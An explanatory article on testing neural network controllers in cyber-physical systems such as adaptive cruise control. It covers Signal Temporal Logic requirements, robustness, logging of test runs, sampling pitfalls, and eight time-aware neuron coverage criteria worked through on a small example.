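# Testing neural network controllers in cyber-physical systems: coverage over consecutive executions

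## Why a neural network controller must be tested over sequences of executions

Cars, chemical reactors and wind turbines all contain cyber-physical systems, in which software measures and steers a physical process. Engineers call the process the plant and the software the controller. Traditionally, the controller is a rule that an engineer can write down. A PID controller, for example, computes its command from the current error, the sum of past errors and a term that anticipates the next ones. Engineers now also use neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters set by training. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, trained networks for nine industrial systems that shipped with traditional controllers, and found that the networks did not always do better. The learned versions also tend to be larger. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural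 Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared traditional and learned versions of eight systems and counted on average 25.7% more core functional blocks and 20.5% more connections in the models with learned controllers.

Nobody can read a network's parameters as rules, so much of the case for its safety has to come from tests. Testers therefore need a coverage criterion, which is a rule for measuring how much of the network's behaviour their tests have exercised. The early criteria for neural networks come mostly from work on classifiers, where each picture or file is a separate test. A controller, however, runs many times a second, and its effect on the plant depends on the whole series of its outputs.

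### The control loop

Adaptive cruise control is a convenient example because researchers use it often and the physics is simple. A car with this system (the ego car) follows another car (the lead car) in the same lane. *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, from MathWorks, describes the version that most of the research models are based on. A radar measures the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. When the distance is at least the safe distance, the controller aims for the speed the driver has set. When the distance is shorter, it aims to restore the safe distance. The safe distance is 10 m plus the distance the ego car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, or 38 m at 20 m/s and 52 m at 30 m/s. The controller's only output is an acceleration for the ego car, between −3 and 2 m/s².

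In the original model, a traditional controller computes that acceleration by predicting the motion of both cars a short way ahead. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) replaced this controller with a neural network in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the record of a yearly competition between verification tools. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and takes five inputs: the set speed, the 1.4-second time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance and the relative speed.

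*Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of the loop. At each moment, the network receives the plant's state and an external signal, and it outputs a control action. How the plant's state then changes depends on that action and on its current state. In cruise control, the plant is the ego car, and the external signal is the lead car's speed and position.

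Suppose the ego car is doing 30 m/s, 50 m behind a lead car that is doing 28 m/s. The gap is 2 m short of the safe distance, and the network outputs −1 m/s². A tenth of a second later the ego car's speed is 29.9 m/s and the gap is about 49.8 m. These numbers go into the network, a new acceleration comes out, and the cycle repeats. (A real car takes a moment to reach the acceleration that the controller commands. The model includes this lag, and the arithmetic here leaves it out.)

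### Executions and runs

The networks in question are feedforward networks: numbers enter at the input layer and pass through a series of hidden layers to the output, with no path leading back. Each neuron takes the outputs φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function σ:

φ = σ(b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ)

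The result φ is the neuron's output. A common choice for σ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The control action is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.

An execution is one pass of inputs through the network, which gives one control action. A run is one simulation of the whole system under one external signal. The cruise controller executes every 0.1 s, so the 80-second simulation in the MathWorks model contains 800 executions. With 100 neurons, the network produces 80,000 neuron outputs in that run. Other systems execute less often. For example, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues include issues one advisory per second.

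A feedforward network has no memory. The same five numbers give the same acceleration whether the car has been braking for ten seconds or has only just met the lead car. The system as a whole still has a history, because the plant has one. Write y₀ for the plant's state at the start, u₀ for the external signal and c₀ for the network's action. Then:

c₀ = N(u₀, y₀), y₁ = F(y₀, c₀), c₁ = N(u₁, y₁), y₂ = F(y₁, c₁), …

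Here N is the network and F is the physics of the plant over one control period. The state y₂ depends on both c₀ and c₁, and by the hundredth execution the input depends on all 99 earlier actions. A memoryless function can produce behaviour over time in this way because speed accumulates past accelerations and position accumulates past speeds.

### Small errors that last

The size of an error in one execution is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does. Suppose the ego car should brake for 10 s, or 100 executions, and nothing later corrects a mistake. If the network brakes 0.1 m/s² too weakly throughout, the car travels ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5 m too far. If it brakes 2 m/s² too weakly in only the first execution, the car is 0.2 m/s too fast after that tenth of a second and travels about 2 m too far by the end of the 10 s. The first error is twenty times smaller but adds two and a half times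 the distance, because it lasts for all 100 executions.

The same arithmetic works for other patterns. An error in one execution costs its size, times 0.1 s, times the time that remains.

| Error in braking over 100 executions | Gap lost after 10 s |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s² too weak in every execution | 5 m |
| 2 m/s² too weak in the first execution only | 2 m |
| 0.1 m/s² too weak in the first execution only | 0.1 m |
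| 0.1 m/s² too weak for 50 executions, then 0.1 too strong for 50 | 2.5 m |
| 0.1 m/s² too weak and 0.1 too strong by turns | 0.05 m |

The bottom two rows contain the same errors, fifty of each sign, in a different order, yet their effects differ by a factor of fifty. Adding back the car's lag changes little. With the half-second lag of the MathWorks model, the 5 m becomes about 4.5 m and the 2 m becomes about 1.9 m.

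Leaving out feedback is a bigger simplification. In the closed loop, the next input includes the shorter gap, and a well-trained network responds by braking harder, so most errors shrink before they matter. But the same network produces the correction. If training left it inaccurate when the gap is too short, each new execution repeats the mistake. When an error lasts 10 s in a closed loop, the network has failed to correct it in a hundred executions, which makes the error more worrying than it appears from the open-loop sum.

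How much a single execution matters also depends on the length of the control period. At one execution per second, one action that is wrong by 2 m/s² leads to a position error of 19 m after 10 s. A single execution matters less the faster the controller runs relative to the plant.

### Obstacles to judging one output at a time

Lyu and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing the network like an image classifier, by checking its output for each input against the right answer. They encountered these obstacles while building Tactical, a method for finding the neurons responsible for a failure.

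They call one of the obstacles non-modularity, meaning that a tester can judge the controller only as part of the whole system. A tester can feed any five numbers into the cruise control network and read off an acceleration, but many such combinations never arise on the road, and those that do depend on what the network did earlier. Whether the acceleration was a good one also depends on how the car responds to it. Sasaki and colleagues write that most work in formal verification, a neighbouring field that tries to prove properties of networks mathematically, checks conditions on a network's inputs and outputs in isolation, and that reasoning about networks inside control systems remains a key challenge. The obstacle does not apply to perception networks, such as those that recognise objects in a camera image. Lyu and colleagues leave these out because testers can examine them separately.

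Another obstacle is the lack of ground truth. Unlike a picture of a handwritten 7, which has a correct label, a gap of 49.8 m at 29.9 m/s has no single correct acceleration, since −1.0 and −1.3 m/s² may both lead to a safe drive.

Some networks learn by imitating another controller, which gives testers an apparently correct action to compare against. One benchmark in the competition report, a simple model of a car that has to reach a target position, has such a network. Comparing the network with its teacher is useful for finding odd behaviour, but it is a poor measure of danger. As the table above shows, a deviation of 2 m/s² can do less harm than one of 0.1 m/s². Lyu and colleagues instead judge the actions indirectly, by whether the whole run meets a requirement on the system written in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for signals over time.

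Their remaining obstacle is what they call temporal decision logic. A failure often results from a sub-sequence of actions over an interval rather than from a single action. In their cruise control example, the gap must never fall below 10 m, but it does at some instant τ. The likely cause is that the network failed to slow the car enough in the interval before τ. At τ, the network may well be braking as hard as it can, so a tester who inspected only that execution would find nothing wrong with it.

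### Neuron coverage over separate inputs

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have executed, such as the share of its statements or branches. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, point out that some safety standards require 100% statement coverage for critical software. Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because the code performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input is. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the systems they tested, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons.

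They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. Fix a threshold, such as 0. An input activates a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds the threshold. The neuron coverage of a set of test inputs is the number of neurons that at least one input activates, divided by the number of neurons in the network. In their worked example, a picture of a red car activates five neurons out of eight, which gives a coverage of 0.625. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all" inputs where the text plainly means "at least one". Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, state it correctly.)

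Ma and colleagues added several finer measures. One of them, top-k neuron coverage, replaces the fixed threshold with a rank. For each input, take the k neurons with the highest outputs in each layer. Collect these neurons over all the inputs in the test set T, and divide by the total number of neurons N:

top-k coverage = |⋃ₓ∈T ⋃ᵢ topₖ(x, i)| / |N|

where topₖ(x, i) is the set of the k most active neurons in layer i for input x. On VGG-19, a large image classifier, 5,000 ordinary test images gave a top-1 coverage of 58.8% and a top-3 coverage of 81.6%. In other words, about two neurons in five never led their layer on any of the images. Ma and colleagues also count "top-k patterns", which record the leading neurons of every layer together. They describe a pattern as a sequence, but the sequence runs through the layers of the network for one input and has nothing to do with time.

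Both measures suited the tests used at the time, which consisted of separate inputs even when the network's job was to steer. Pei and colleagues tested three steering networks on frames from a driving dataset. In their best-known example, the network correctly steers left on the original frame but steers right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. They describe this as a crash, but the test uses a single frame and involves no moving car. Whether a car would hit the rail depends on how many frames in a row produce the wrong angle and on what the network outputs once the view has changed.

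A tester can use the 800 inputs of a cruise control run as the test set without changing the formulas, but the result doesn't depend on when or for how long a neuron is active. Both formulas take a union over a set, so reordering or repeating the inputs doesn't change the coverage. For example, a neuron might weaken the braking by 0.1 m/s² whenever its output is above the threshold. Over 10 s, the car travels 10 cm farther if the neuron is above the threshold only in the first execution, and 5 m farther if it stays above for all 100. Neuron coverage counts the neuron once in both cases.

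Usman and colleagues observe that almost every test exercises almost every neuron of a network, so covering a neuron once or a few times may not be enough to expose a fault. Their tool DNNCov therefore also records how many tests cover each neuron. This count would distinguish the two cases of the imaginary neuron, with 1 in one case and 100 in the other, but it doesn't capture when the neuron is covered. Suppose the neuron is above the threshold in 50 of the 100 executions. The car loses 3.75 m by the end if these are the first 50 executions and 1.25 m if they are the last 50, yet the count is 50 both times. To separate such cases, the condition on the neuron has to include time, for instance by requiring its output to stay above the threshold for a given duration. Zhang and colleagues proposed eight time-aware criteria in their FalsifAI work, published in 2023 and also presented under the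 title *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*.

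## Stating the requirement and recording the test runs

Zhang and colleagues' eight criteria apply to recorded runs. Before computing any of them, a tester needs a requirement precise enough to classify each run as a pass or a failure, and a log of every neuron's activity throughout the run.

### Requirements in Signal Temporal Logic

"The car must keep a safe gap" leaves open how large the gap must be and during which part of the run. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) settles both. Its smallest unit is the atomic condition, a comparison on the signals at one instant, such as gap ≥ 10 m. "Not", "and" and "or" combine conditions, and three operators extend them over time:

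- always[a,b] φ: φ holds at every instant from a to b seconds from now.
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at one or more instants from a to b seconds from now.
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some instant from a to b seconds from now, and φ holds at every instant before it.

In papers, □ usually means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". For the outermost operator, "now" is the start of the run. For an operator inside another one, "now" is each moment the outer operator covers.

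A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, but testers also want to know by how much. Robustness gives that number. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, set out the rules for a closely related logic, and they carry over to STL. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f > c, or f ≥ c | f(t) − c |
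| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | for each t′ from t+a to t+b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, ·) before t′; then take the largest result |

Suppose the gap must always be at least 10 m, and the sampled gaps are 14, 12, 10.5, 9.2 and 11 m. The margins are 4, 2, 0.5, −0.8 and 1 m. The robustness for "always" is the smallest margin, −0.8 m. For "eventually at least 10 m", it is the largest, 4 m.

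A positive robustness value means that the run satisfies the requirement, and a negative value means that the run violates it. A value of exactly zero doesn't determine which is the case. Fainekos and Pappas also prove that the verdict is the same for any signal whose distance from the recorded one is less than the absolute value of the robustness. In the example, the run would still violate the requirement if every gap were 0.7 m larger.

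Robustness has two weaknesses as a summary of a run. First, it depends only on the worst instant, so a car that spends 20 s at 9.2 m also scores −0.8. Second, it compares quantities in different units. One cruise control requirement limits both the gap and the speed. If the speed is 0.5 m/s below its limit of 30 m/s and the gap is 8.7 m larger than necessary, the robustness is the smaller margin, 0.5, and small changes in the gap don't affect it. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) call this the scale problem in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, which covers the part of the yearly competition where tools search for inputs that violate a requirement.

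### A requirement on recovery

In another cruise control requirement, the car may come too close as long as it corrects the gap within 5 s. Lyu and colleagues set the limit at 12 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 s, which is 2 m more than the safe distance, so that the rule applies slightly before the gap becomes unsafe. Write m for the gap minus this limit. The requirement is:

always[0,45] (m < 0 → eventually[0,5] m ≥ 0)

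The arrow means "if … then", which is short for "not the first, or the second". The robustness of "not m < 0" at time t is m(t), and that of the "eventually" part is the largest m between t and t + 5. Since that stretch includes t itself, the second number is never the smaller one. The robustness of the whole formula is therefore:

ρ = min over t in [0,45] of (max over t′ in [t, t+5] of m(t′))

In words, the car must reach the limit at least once in every 5-second stretch. Here are two imaginary runs, with m measured in metres once every second. In both runs, m stays at 1 metre after the last reading shown.

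| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run B | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Run A satisfies the requirement with a robustness of 1 and run B violates it with a robustness of −0.5, even though run A is worse at every reading from 1 s to 5 s. A single reading can't show whether a run passes, because m can be negative in a run that passes and positive in one that fails. The violation in run B consists of six negative readings in a row, or 51 if the tester takes one every 0.1 s.

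The formula also accepts a car that is 3 m too close nearly all the time, as long as it touches the limit for an instant every 5 s. One of the competition's benchmarks, in which a neural network positions a levitating magnet, uses the stricter pattern eventually[0,2] always[0,1]. When the position error exceeds its tolerance, the magnet must start a period of at least 1 s inside the tolerance within the next 2 s.

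Nested operators also determine how long a run must last. In the cruise control rule, the outer operator extends to 45 s and the inner one covers up to 5 s more, so the run must last 50 s.

### The benchmark requirements

Lyu and colleagues test their fault-finding method on four systems with six requirements. Two of these systems, cruise control and fuel control, also appear in the code published with *FalsifAI*, whose third system is a power converter.

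| System | Requirement | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | always[0,50] (gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × speed, and speed ≤ 30) | Staying within limits |
| Cruise control | always[0,45] (m < 0 → eventually[0,5] m ≥ 0) | Recovery by a deadline |
| Fuel control | always[0,30] (μ ≤ 0.2) | Staying within a limit |
| Fuel control | always[10,28.5] (μ > 0.1 → eventually[0,1.5] μ ≤ 0.1) | Recovery by a deadline |
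| Water tank | \|error\| ≤ 0.86 throughout 4–5 s, 9–10 s and 14–15 s | Settling by set times |
| Steam condenser | always[30,35] (87 ≤ pressure ≤ 87.5) | Holding a steady state |

The fuel control system is a Toyota model of an engine. The network receives the engine speed, the throttle angle, the air flow and the measured air-to-fuel ratio, and outputs the amount of fuel. μ is the relative deviation of the ratio from 14.7, so μ ≤ 0.2 allows ratios from about 11.8 to 17.6. This limit varies between sources, so a statement that a fuel controller "satisfies its requirement" means little without it. The web page *Benchmarks*, which describes the same four systems, sets the limit at 0.15, so a run in which μ peaks at 0.17 fails there but passes with a limit of 0.2. The competition has a requirement for the Toyota model with a limit of 0.007.

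The fuel recovery rule ignores the first 10 s, so even a long deviation during start-up doesn't count.

In the water tank, the network controls the level by adjusting the inflow, and the error is the difference between the actual level and a reference level. The requirement applies only to the last second of each 5-second period, so a large overshoot at 2 s doesn't violate it. A tester who cares about overflow needs an additional "always" condition on the level.

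The steam condenser must keep its pressure in a narrow band for the last 5 seconds of a 35-second run while the incoming steam flow varies. The highest possible robustness is 0.25, because that is half the width of the band. This is another reason not to compare robustness values between systems.

### Reducing an input signal to a few numbers

In cruise control, the tester chooses the lead car's acceleration over the whole run. At one value per 0.1 s, a 50-second run needs 500 values, which is too many for most search methods. Testers therefore choose values at a few control points and fill in the rest by a fixed rule. A piecewise constant signal holds each value until the next point. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, and a common smooth alternative uses cubic curves.

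With five equally spaced points and constant pieces, the 500 numbers become five, and the lead car holds each acceleration for 10 s. The test suite then can't include a lead car that brakes hard for 3 s and speeds up again, so searching over the five numbers can't reveal whether the network mishandles that manoeuvre. The tester can add points or let the switching times vary, but either change enlarges the search space.

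The choice of input signal made a large difference on the steam condenser. Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024), in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, compared several kinds of signal on a version of the condenser with a recurrent network, which has internal memory. They used four search methods and allowed up to 1,000 simulations per attempt. Piecewise constant, linear and smooth signals with up to five parameters never violated the requirement, and neither did sine waves. The searches did find violations with pulses, which alternate between two values. When the pulses had three parameters (the lower value, the period and the width), the best search method found a violation in all five attempts, after 126 simulations on average.

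The piecewise signals had as many parameters, but five parameters give such a signal only three levels and two switching times, while a pulse can switch many times in 35 s with fewer parameters. An earlier counterexample, which switched periodically between the extremes of the allowed steam flow, had already suggested using a pulse. Ramezani and colleagues also let the search vary all five parameters of the pulse, but this didn't help. The same method succeeded in only three out of five attempts and took 432 simulations on average.

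No tool that attempted the condenser in the 2026 competition found a violation. Judging by the pulses, this result is due at least as much to the inputs and search methods as to the safety of the controller.

Restricting the input signals can also make violations easier to find. For an automatic gearbox that must stay in first gear for 2.5 s after engaging it, Khandait and colleagues report that random sampling found a violation in one of ten trials with free piecewise continuous signals, and in all ten with the prescribed piecewise constant signals. A tester should therefore report the signal shape, the number of points and the allowed range with any result, and try more than one shape before concluding that a requirement holds.

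### The record of a run

For each test, Lyu and colleagues keep the system's output signals and a matrix of neuron outputs, with one row per neuron and one column per instant. The time-aware criteria need the whole matrix. A summary such as each neuron's highest output would show whether the neuron ever passed a threshold, but not how long it stayed above it or whether its output was rising. The full matrix takes little storage. At eight bytes each, the 80,000 neuron outputs of the cruise control run take up 640 kB, and a hundred such runs take up 64 MB.

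Alongside the matrix, the tester should record the network's inputs, the control actions, the plant signals and the time of each entry. The tester also needs to record the external signal and the starting state so that someone else can repeat the run. Competitors submit these to Khandait and colleagues, who check that the input stays within the allowed range and that the verdict is correct.

The validation program once rejected some fuel control results because the throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees, and the rules require it to be below that. The angle in the tests was slightly below 61.2, but exporting it to a file had rounded it up. Rounding can also move a neuron output across a nearby threshold, so the log should keep full precision.

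The last item is the time τ when a violation begins, such as the first instant when the gap is below 10 m. Lyu and colleagues examine the neurons only up to τ. When a run passes, they set τ to the end of the run.

For a recovery requirement, τ is less obvious. In run B above, the gap first falls short at 1 s, but the car still has until 6 s to correct it. Setting τ to 1 s would exclude the five seconds in which the network failed to recover, which may contain the actions the tester is looking for. It is safer to record both times and to use the deadline as τ when the tester wants to know why the car did not recover.

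### Simulator steps and controller executions

The simulator advances the physics in small steps, and the controller executes at its own period. For example, the competition samples all its models every 0.01 s, while the cruise controller executes every 0.1 s. The network's outputs don't change between executions, so a log of the cruise controller with one row per simulator step contains each output ten times.

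This repetition distorts any measure that counts rows. Suppose a criterion requires a neuron to stay above a threshold for 1 s, which is about ten executions. If the tester checks for ten rows in the simulator's log instead, a neuron that exceeds the threshold in a single execution will pass. A test for a steady rise will miss a neuron whose output rises at every execution, because the output looks flat for most of the log. Fainekos and Pappas avoid confusing counts with durations by pairing every sample with a time stamp and measuring intervals in seconds.

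Executing the network at every simulator step is a worse mistake, because it changes the run itself. With a simulator step of 0.01 s, the network can respond to a new situation up to 0.09 s earlier than the real controller would. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, it can be up to 0.9 m larger when the network responds, and a run may pass only because the simulated controller was faster than the real one.

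The opposite error is to check the plant signals only when the controller executes. The gap may fall below 10 m after one execution and recover before the next. Dropping samples can only raise the minimum computed for "always" and lower the maximum computed for "eventually". One tool in the competition, FalCAuN, ignores some of the behaviour between its samples, and the organisers could not confirm some of the violations it reported.

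Fainekos and Pappas give a bound for this error. If the samples are evenly spaced, every time limit in the formula is a multiple of the spacing and the run is long enough, the true robustness differs from the sampled one by at most the distance the signal can move in one step. When the gap changes by no more than 10 m/s, that is 1 m for samples every 0.1 s and 0.1 m for samples every 0.01 s. A sampled robustness of 0.5 m thus proves nothing at the coarser spacing, but at the finer one it guarantees that the simulated gap never fell below 10 m. (The bound takes the samples themselves as exact, so any error in the simulator's arithmetic comes on top.)

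Coarse sampling can even make a requirement impossible to violate. One competition requirement for fuel control is that μ must stay small from 1 to 5 s after a sudden throttle movement. A movement is sudden if the throttle goes from below 8.8 degrees to above 40 degrees, or the reverse, within 0.05 s. With samples every 0.01 s, that window contains six readings. With samples every 0.1 s, it contains only one, which can't be both below 8.8 and above 40. No movement then counts as sudden, so every run passes with a robustness of at least 15.6, whatever the value of μ. For formulas whose time windows all have nonzero length, Fainekos and Pappas recommend a step shorter than a third of the shortest window, which here means less than about 0.017 s.

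The practical solution is two tables with a common time axis. One has a row per execution for the neurons and control actions, and the other has a row per simulator step for the plant. The simulator's step should also divide the controller's period exactly. With a step of 0.03 s, for instance, an execution due at 0.1 s would not happen until 0.12 s.

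## Computing the eight coverage measures, at one instant and across time

*Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, a short late-breaking paper from November 2021, proposed four of the eight criteria and tried them on adaptive cruise control. The same six researchers extended the set to eight in *FalsifAI*, which went online in July 2022 and appeared in the April 2023 issue of its journal. Other papers cite it as 2022 or 2023.

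In 2025, Lyu and colleagues adapted the eight criteria to trace failures to neurons and renamed some of them. The formulas below are theirs, because the *FalsifAI* article is behind a paywall, so small details may differ from the 2022 versions. The abbreviations in the middle column come from a 2022 poster by the *FalsifAI* team.

| Criterion | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant neuron coverage | NCov | Instant neuron activation (INA) |
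| Instant top-k neuron coverage | TKCov | Instant top-k neuron activation (ITK) |
| Timed neuron coverage | TNCov | Persistent neuron activation (PNA) |
| Timed top-k neuron coverage | TTKCov | Persistent top-k neuron activation (PTK) |
| Positive differential neuron coverage | PDCov | Positive differential neuron activation (PD) |
| Negative differential neuron coverage | NDCov | Negative differential neuron activation (ND) |
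| Monotonic increase neuron coverage | MICov | Monotonic increase neuron activation (MI) |
| Monotonic decrease neuron coverage | MDCov | Monotonic decrease neuron activation (MD) |

"Timed" and "persistent" mean the same thing. Activation is a yes-or-no property of one neuron in one run, and coverage is the share of neurons activated in at least one run.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, classifies all eight measures as needing no training data and as applicable to networks with numerical outputs as well as to classifiers. The second property matters for controllers because their outputs have no class labels.

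### An example layer

All eight criteria can be worked by hand on a small example. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the network executes every 0.5 s. A run of 2.5 s then gives six outputs per neuron:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
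| D | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Neuron A is high throughout, B jumps up and down, C climbs and levels off, and D hardly does anything.

Six of the criteria involve a duration Δ, which a tester must decide how to measure on samples. The formulas include both ends of the window from t to t + Δ, so a 1 s window contains three samples if they are 0.5 s apart. In the cruise control network, which executes every 0.1 s, it contains eleven. One could also argue that each output lasts until the next execution, so that two samples 0.5 s apart cover a full second. Both conventions are defensible, but they give different percentages, so a tester should state which one applies. The results below use the first convention, in which duration runs from the first sample to the last.

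### Conditions at one instant

Write φ(t) for a neuron's output at time t, and let the run last from 0 to τ. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The condition for instant neuron coverage is that the output exceeds a threshold h at some moment:

∃ t ∈ [0, τ]: φ(t) > h

With h = 0.5, neuron A meets the condition at every sample, B at 0.5 s and 1.5 s, and C from 1.5 s onwards. D never gets above 0.1. The coverage is three neurons out of four, or 75%.

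Instant top-k neuron coverage replaces the threshold with a rank:

∃ t ∈ [0, τ]: the neuron is in topₖ(t)

where topₖ(t) is the set of the k neurons with the highest outputs in the layer at time t. The leading neurons in the example are A, B, A, B, A and A. Only A and B ever lead, so the instant top-1 coverage is 50%. The two highest neurons are A and B at 0, 0.5 and 1.5 s, and A and C at 1, 2 and 2.5 s. Instant top-2 coverage is therefore 75%.

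The definition of topₖ does not specify what happens when two neurons have the same output. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, counts every neuron whose output is at least the kth highest in its layer. This rule is reasonable for most layers, but it can inflate coverage for ReLU neurons, which often output exactly 0. Suppose the outputs in a layer are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. The second-highest output is 0, so all four neurons count, and a single execution gives a top-2 coverage of 100% even though three of the neurons contribute nothing. A tester can avoid this by also requiring the output to be above 0.

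When computed on the pooled executions of all runs, the two instant criteria give the same figures as two older criteria, the original neuron coverage and the top-k coverage of Ma and colleagues.

### Conditions that must last

Timed neuron coverage requires the output to stay above the threshold for a whole window:

∃ t ∈ [0, τ − Δ]: ∀ t′ ∈ [t, t + Δ]: φ(t′) > h

With h = 0.5 and Δ = 1 s, a neuron is covered if it has three samples in a row above 0.5. A has six, and C has exactly three, at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 s. B exceeds the threshold at two samples that are not consecutive, so it is not covered. The coverage is 50%.

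Timed top-k neuron coverage is built the same way:

∃ t ∈ [0, τ − Δ]: ∀ t′ ∈ [t, t + Δ]: the neuron is in topₖ(t′)

For top-1 coverage with Δ = 0.5 s, a neuron must rank first in its layer at two consecutive samples. Only A does, at 2 and 2.5 s, so coverage is 25%. No neuron ranks first at three consecutive samples, so coverage for Δ = 1 s is 0%. For top-2 coverage, A is in the top two at every sample, B at 0 and 0.5 s, and C at 2 and 2.5 s, so coverage for Δ = 0.5 s is 75%. Only A stays in the top two for three consecutive samples, so coverage for Δ = 1 s is 25%.

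The reason for these criteria, according to Lyu and colleagues, is that a neuron that stays active may be holding the control action constant, for example during long, even braking. They also call all eight criteria proxy measures. This caution is justified because a neuron acts on the plant only through its outgoing weights. If those weights are close to zero, the neuron can stay above the threshold for the whole run without noticeably affecting the acceleration.

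The words "without a break" are essential to the definition, but summaries sometimes omit them. Guo and colleagues describe timed top-k coverage as the share of neurons in the top k "across multiple timestamps", which could include separate moments. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts neuron coverage to large language models, where the time steps are the successive pieces of text that the model generates. Its looser "frequent" criterion counts a neuron if its output exceeds h at more than r time steps of one test, whether or not these are consecutive. With h = 0.5 and r = 1, it would include B, which is above the threshold at two separate samples. In a text generator, a neuron that is repeatedly active may well matter as much as one that stays active. In a car, 1 s of unbroken weak braking differs from ten separate tenths of a second of it, because the controller can correct the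 error in between.

### Conditions on change

The remaining four criteria look at how the output moves. Positive differential coverage requires a rise of more than h within a window, and negative differential coverage a fall of more than h:

PD: ∃ t ∈ [0, τ − Δ]: ∃ t₁, t₂ ∈ [t, t + Δ] with t₁ < t₂: φ(t₂) − φ(t₁) > h

ND: ∃ t ∈ [0, τ − Δ]: ∃ t₁, t₂ ∈ [t, t + Δ] with t₁ < t₂: φ(t₁) − φ(t₂) > h

Lyu (2023), in *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the positive version as the neuron's activation value increasing by more than a threshold within an interval. If the run is at least Δ long, the outer window is unnecessary, and it is enough to find two moments at most Δ apart between which the output rises by more than h. How the output changes between those moments doesn't matter.

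Here h is the size of a change, not a level, so there is no reason to give it the same value as in instant coverage. With h = 0.4 and Δ = 0.5 s, only B rises enough, from 0.2 to 0.85 in the first half second. B is also the only neuron that falls enough, from 0.85 to 0.3, so both coverages are 25%. C ends up higher than B over the last second, but its largest rise in half a second is 0.2, which is too small to count.

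The monotonic criteria ignore the size of the change and ask only whether the output keeps moving in one direction. Lyu and colleagues print the condition for an increase as follows:

∃ t ∈ [0, τ − Δ]: ∀ t₁, t₂ ∈ [t, t + Δ]: (t₂ − t₁) · (φ(t₂) − φ(t₁)) > 0

The product is positive when the later output is higher, whichever of t₁ and t₂ comes first. The formula for a decrease uses "< 0" instead. No neuron can satisfy either formula as literally written, because "every t₁ and t₂" includes the case where they are the same moment and the product is 0. Adding the condition t₁ ≠ t₂ fixes this. With sampled outputs, an increase means that each output in the window is higher than the one before it.

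With Δ = 1 s, a neuron is covered for monotonic increase if three consecutive samples rise. C meets this condition at the start (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) and A meets it at the end (0.7, 0.8, 0.9), although few people would call A a rising neuron. The monotonic increase coverage is therefore 50%. No neuron falls twice in a row, so the monotonic decrease coverage is 0%.

The inequality has to be strict. If equal neighbours were allowed, D would count as increasing because of 0, 0, 0.1 and as decreasing because of 0.1, 0.1, 0. The two figures would then become 75% and 25%. Worse, a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 for the whole run would count as both increasing and decreasing.

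Lyu and colleagues suggest that a rapid change in a neuron's output may correspond to an action that the controller should apply only briefly. Positive differential coverage measures rises in neuron output, which don't necessarily make the car speed up. If a neuron has a negative effect on acceleration, a rise in its output makes the car brake harder.

### One number per neuron

A tester who computes a yes or no for each neuron has to start again whenever Δ changes. It is more practical to store, for each neuron, the longest time a condition held, or the shortest time in which a change of the required size happened. For the example:

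| Quantity (s) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time above 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | never |
| Longest time as the highest neuron | 0.5 | 0 | never | never |
| Longest time among the two highest | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |
| Shortest time to rise by more than 0.4 | never | 0.5 | 1.5 | never |
| Shortest time to fall by more than 0.4 | never | 0.5 | never | never |
| Longest unbroken rise | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
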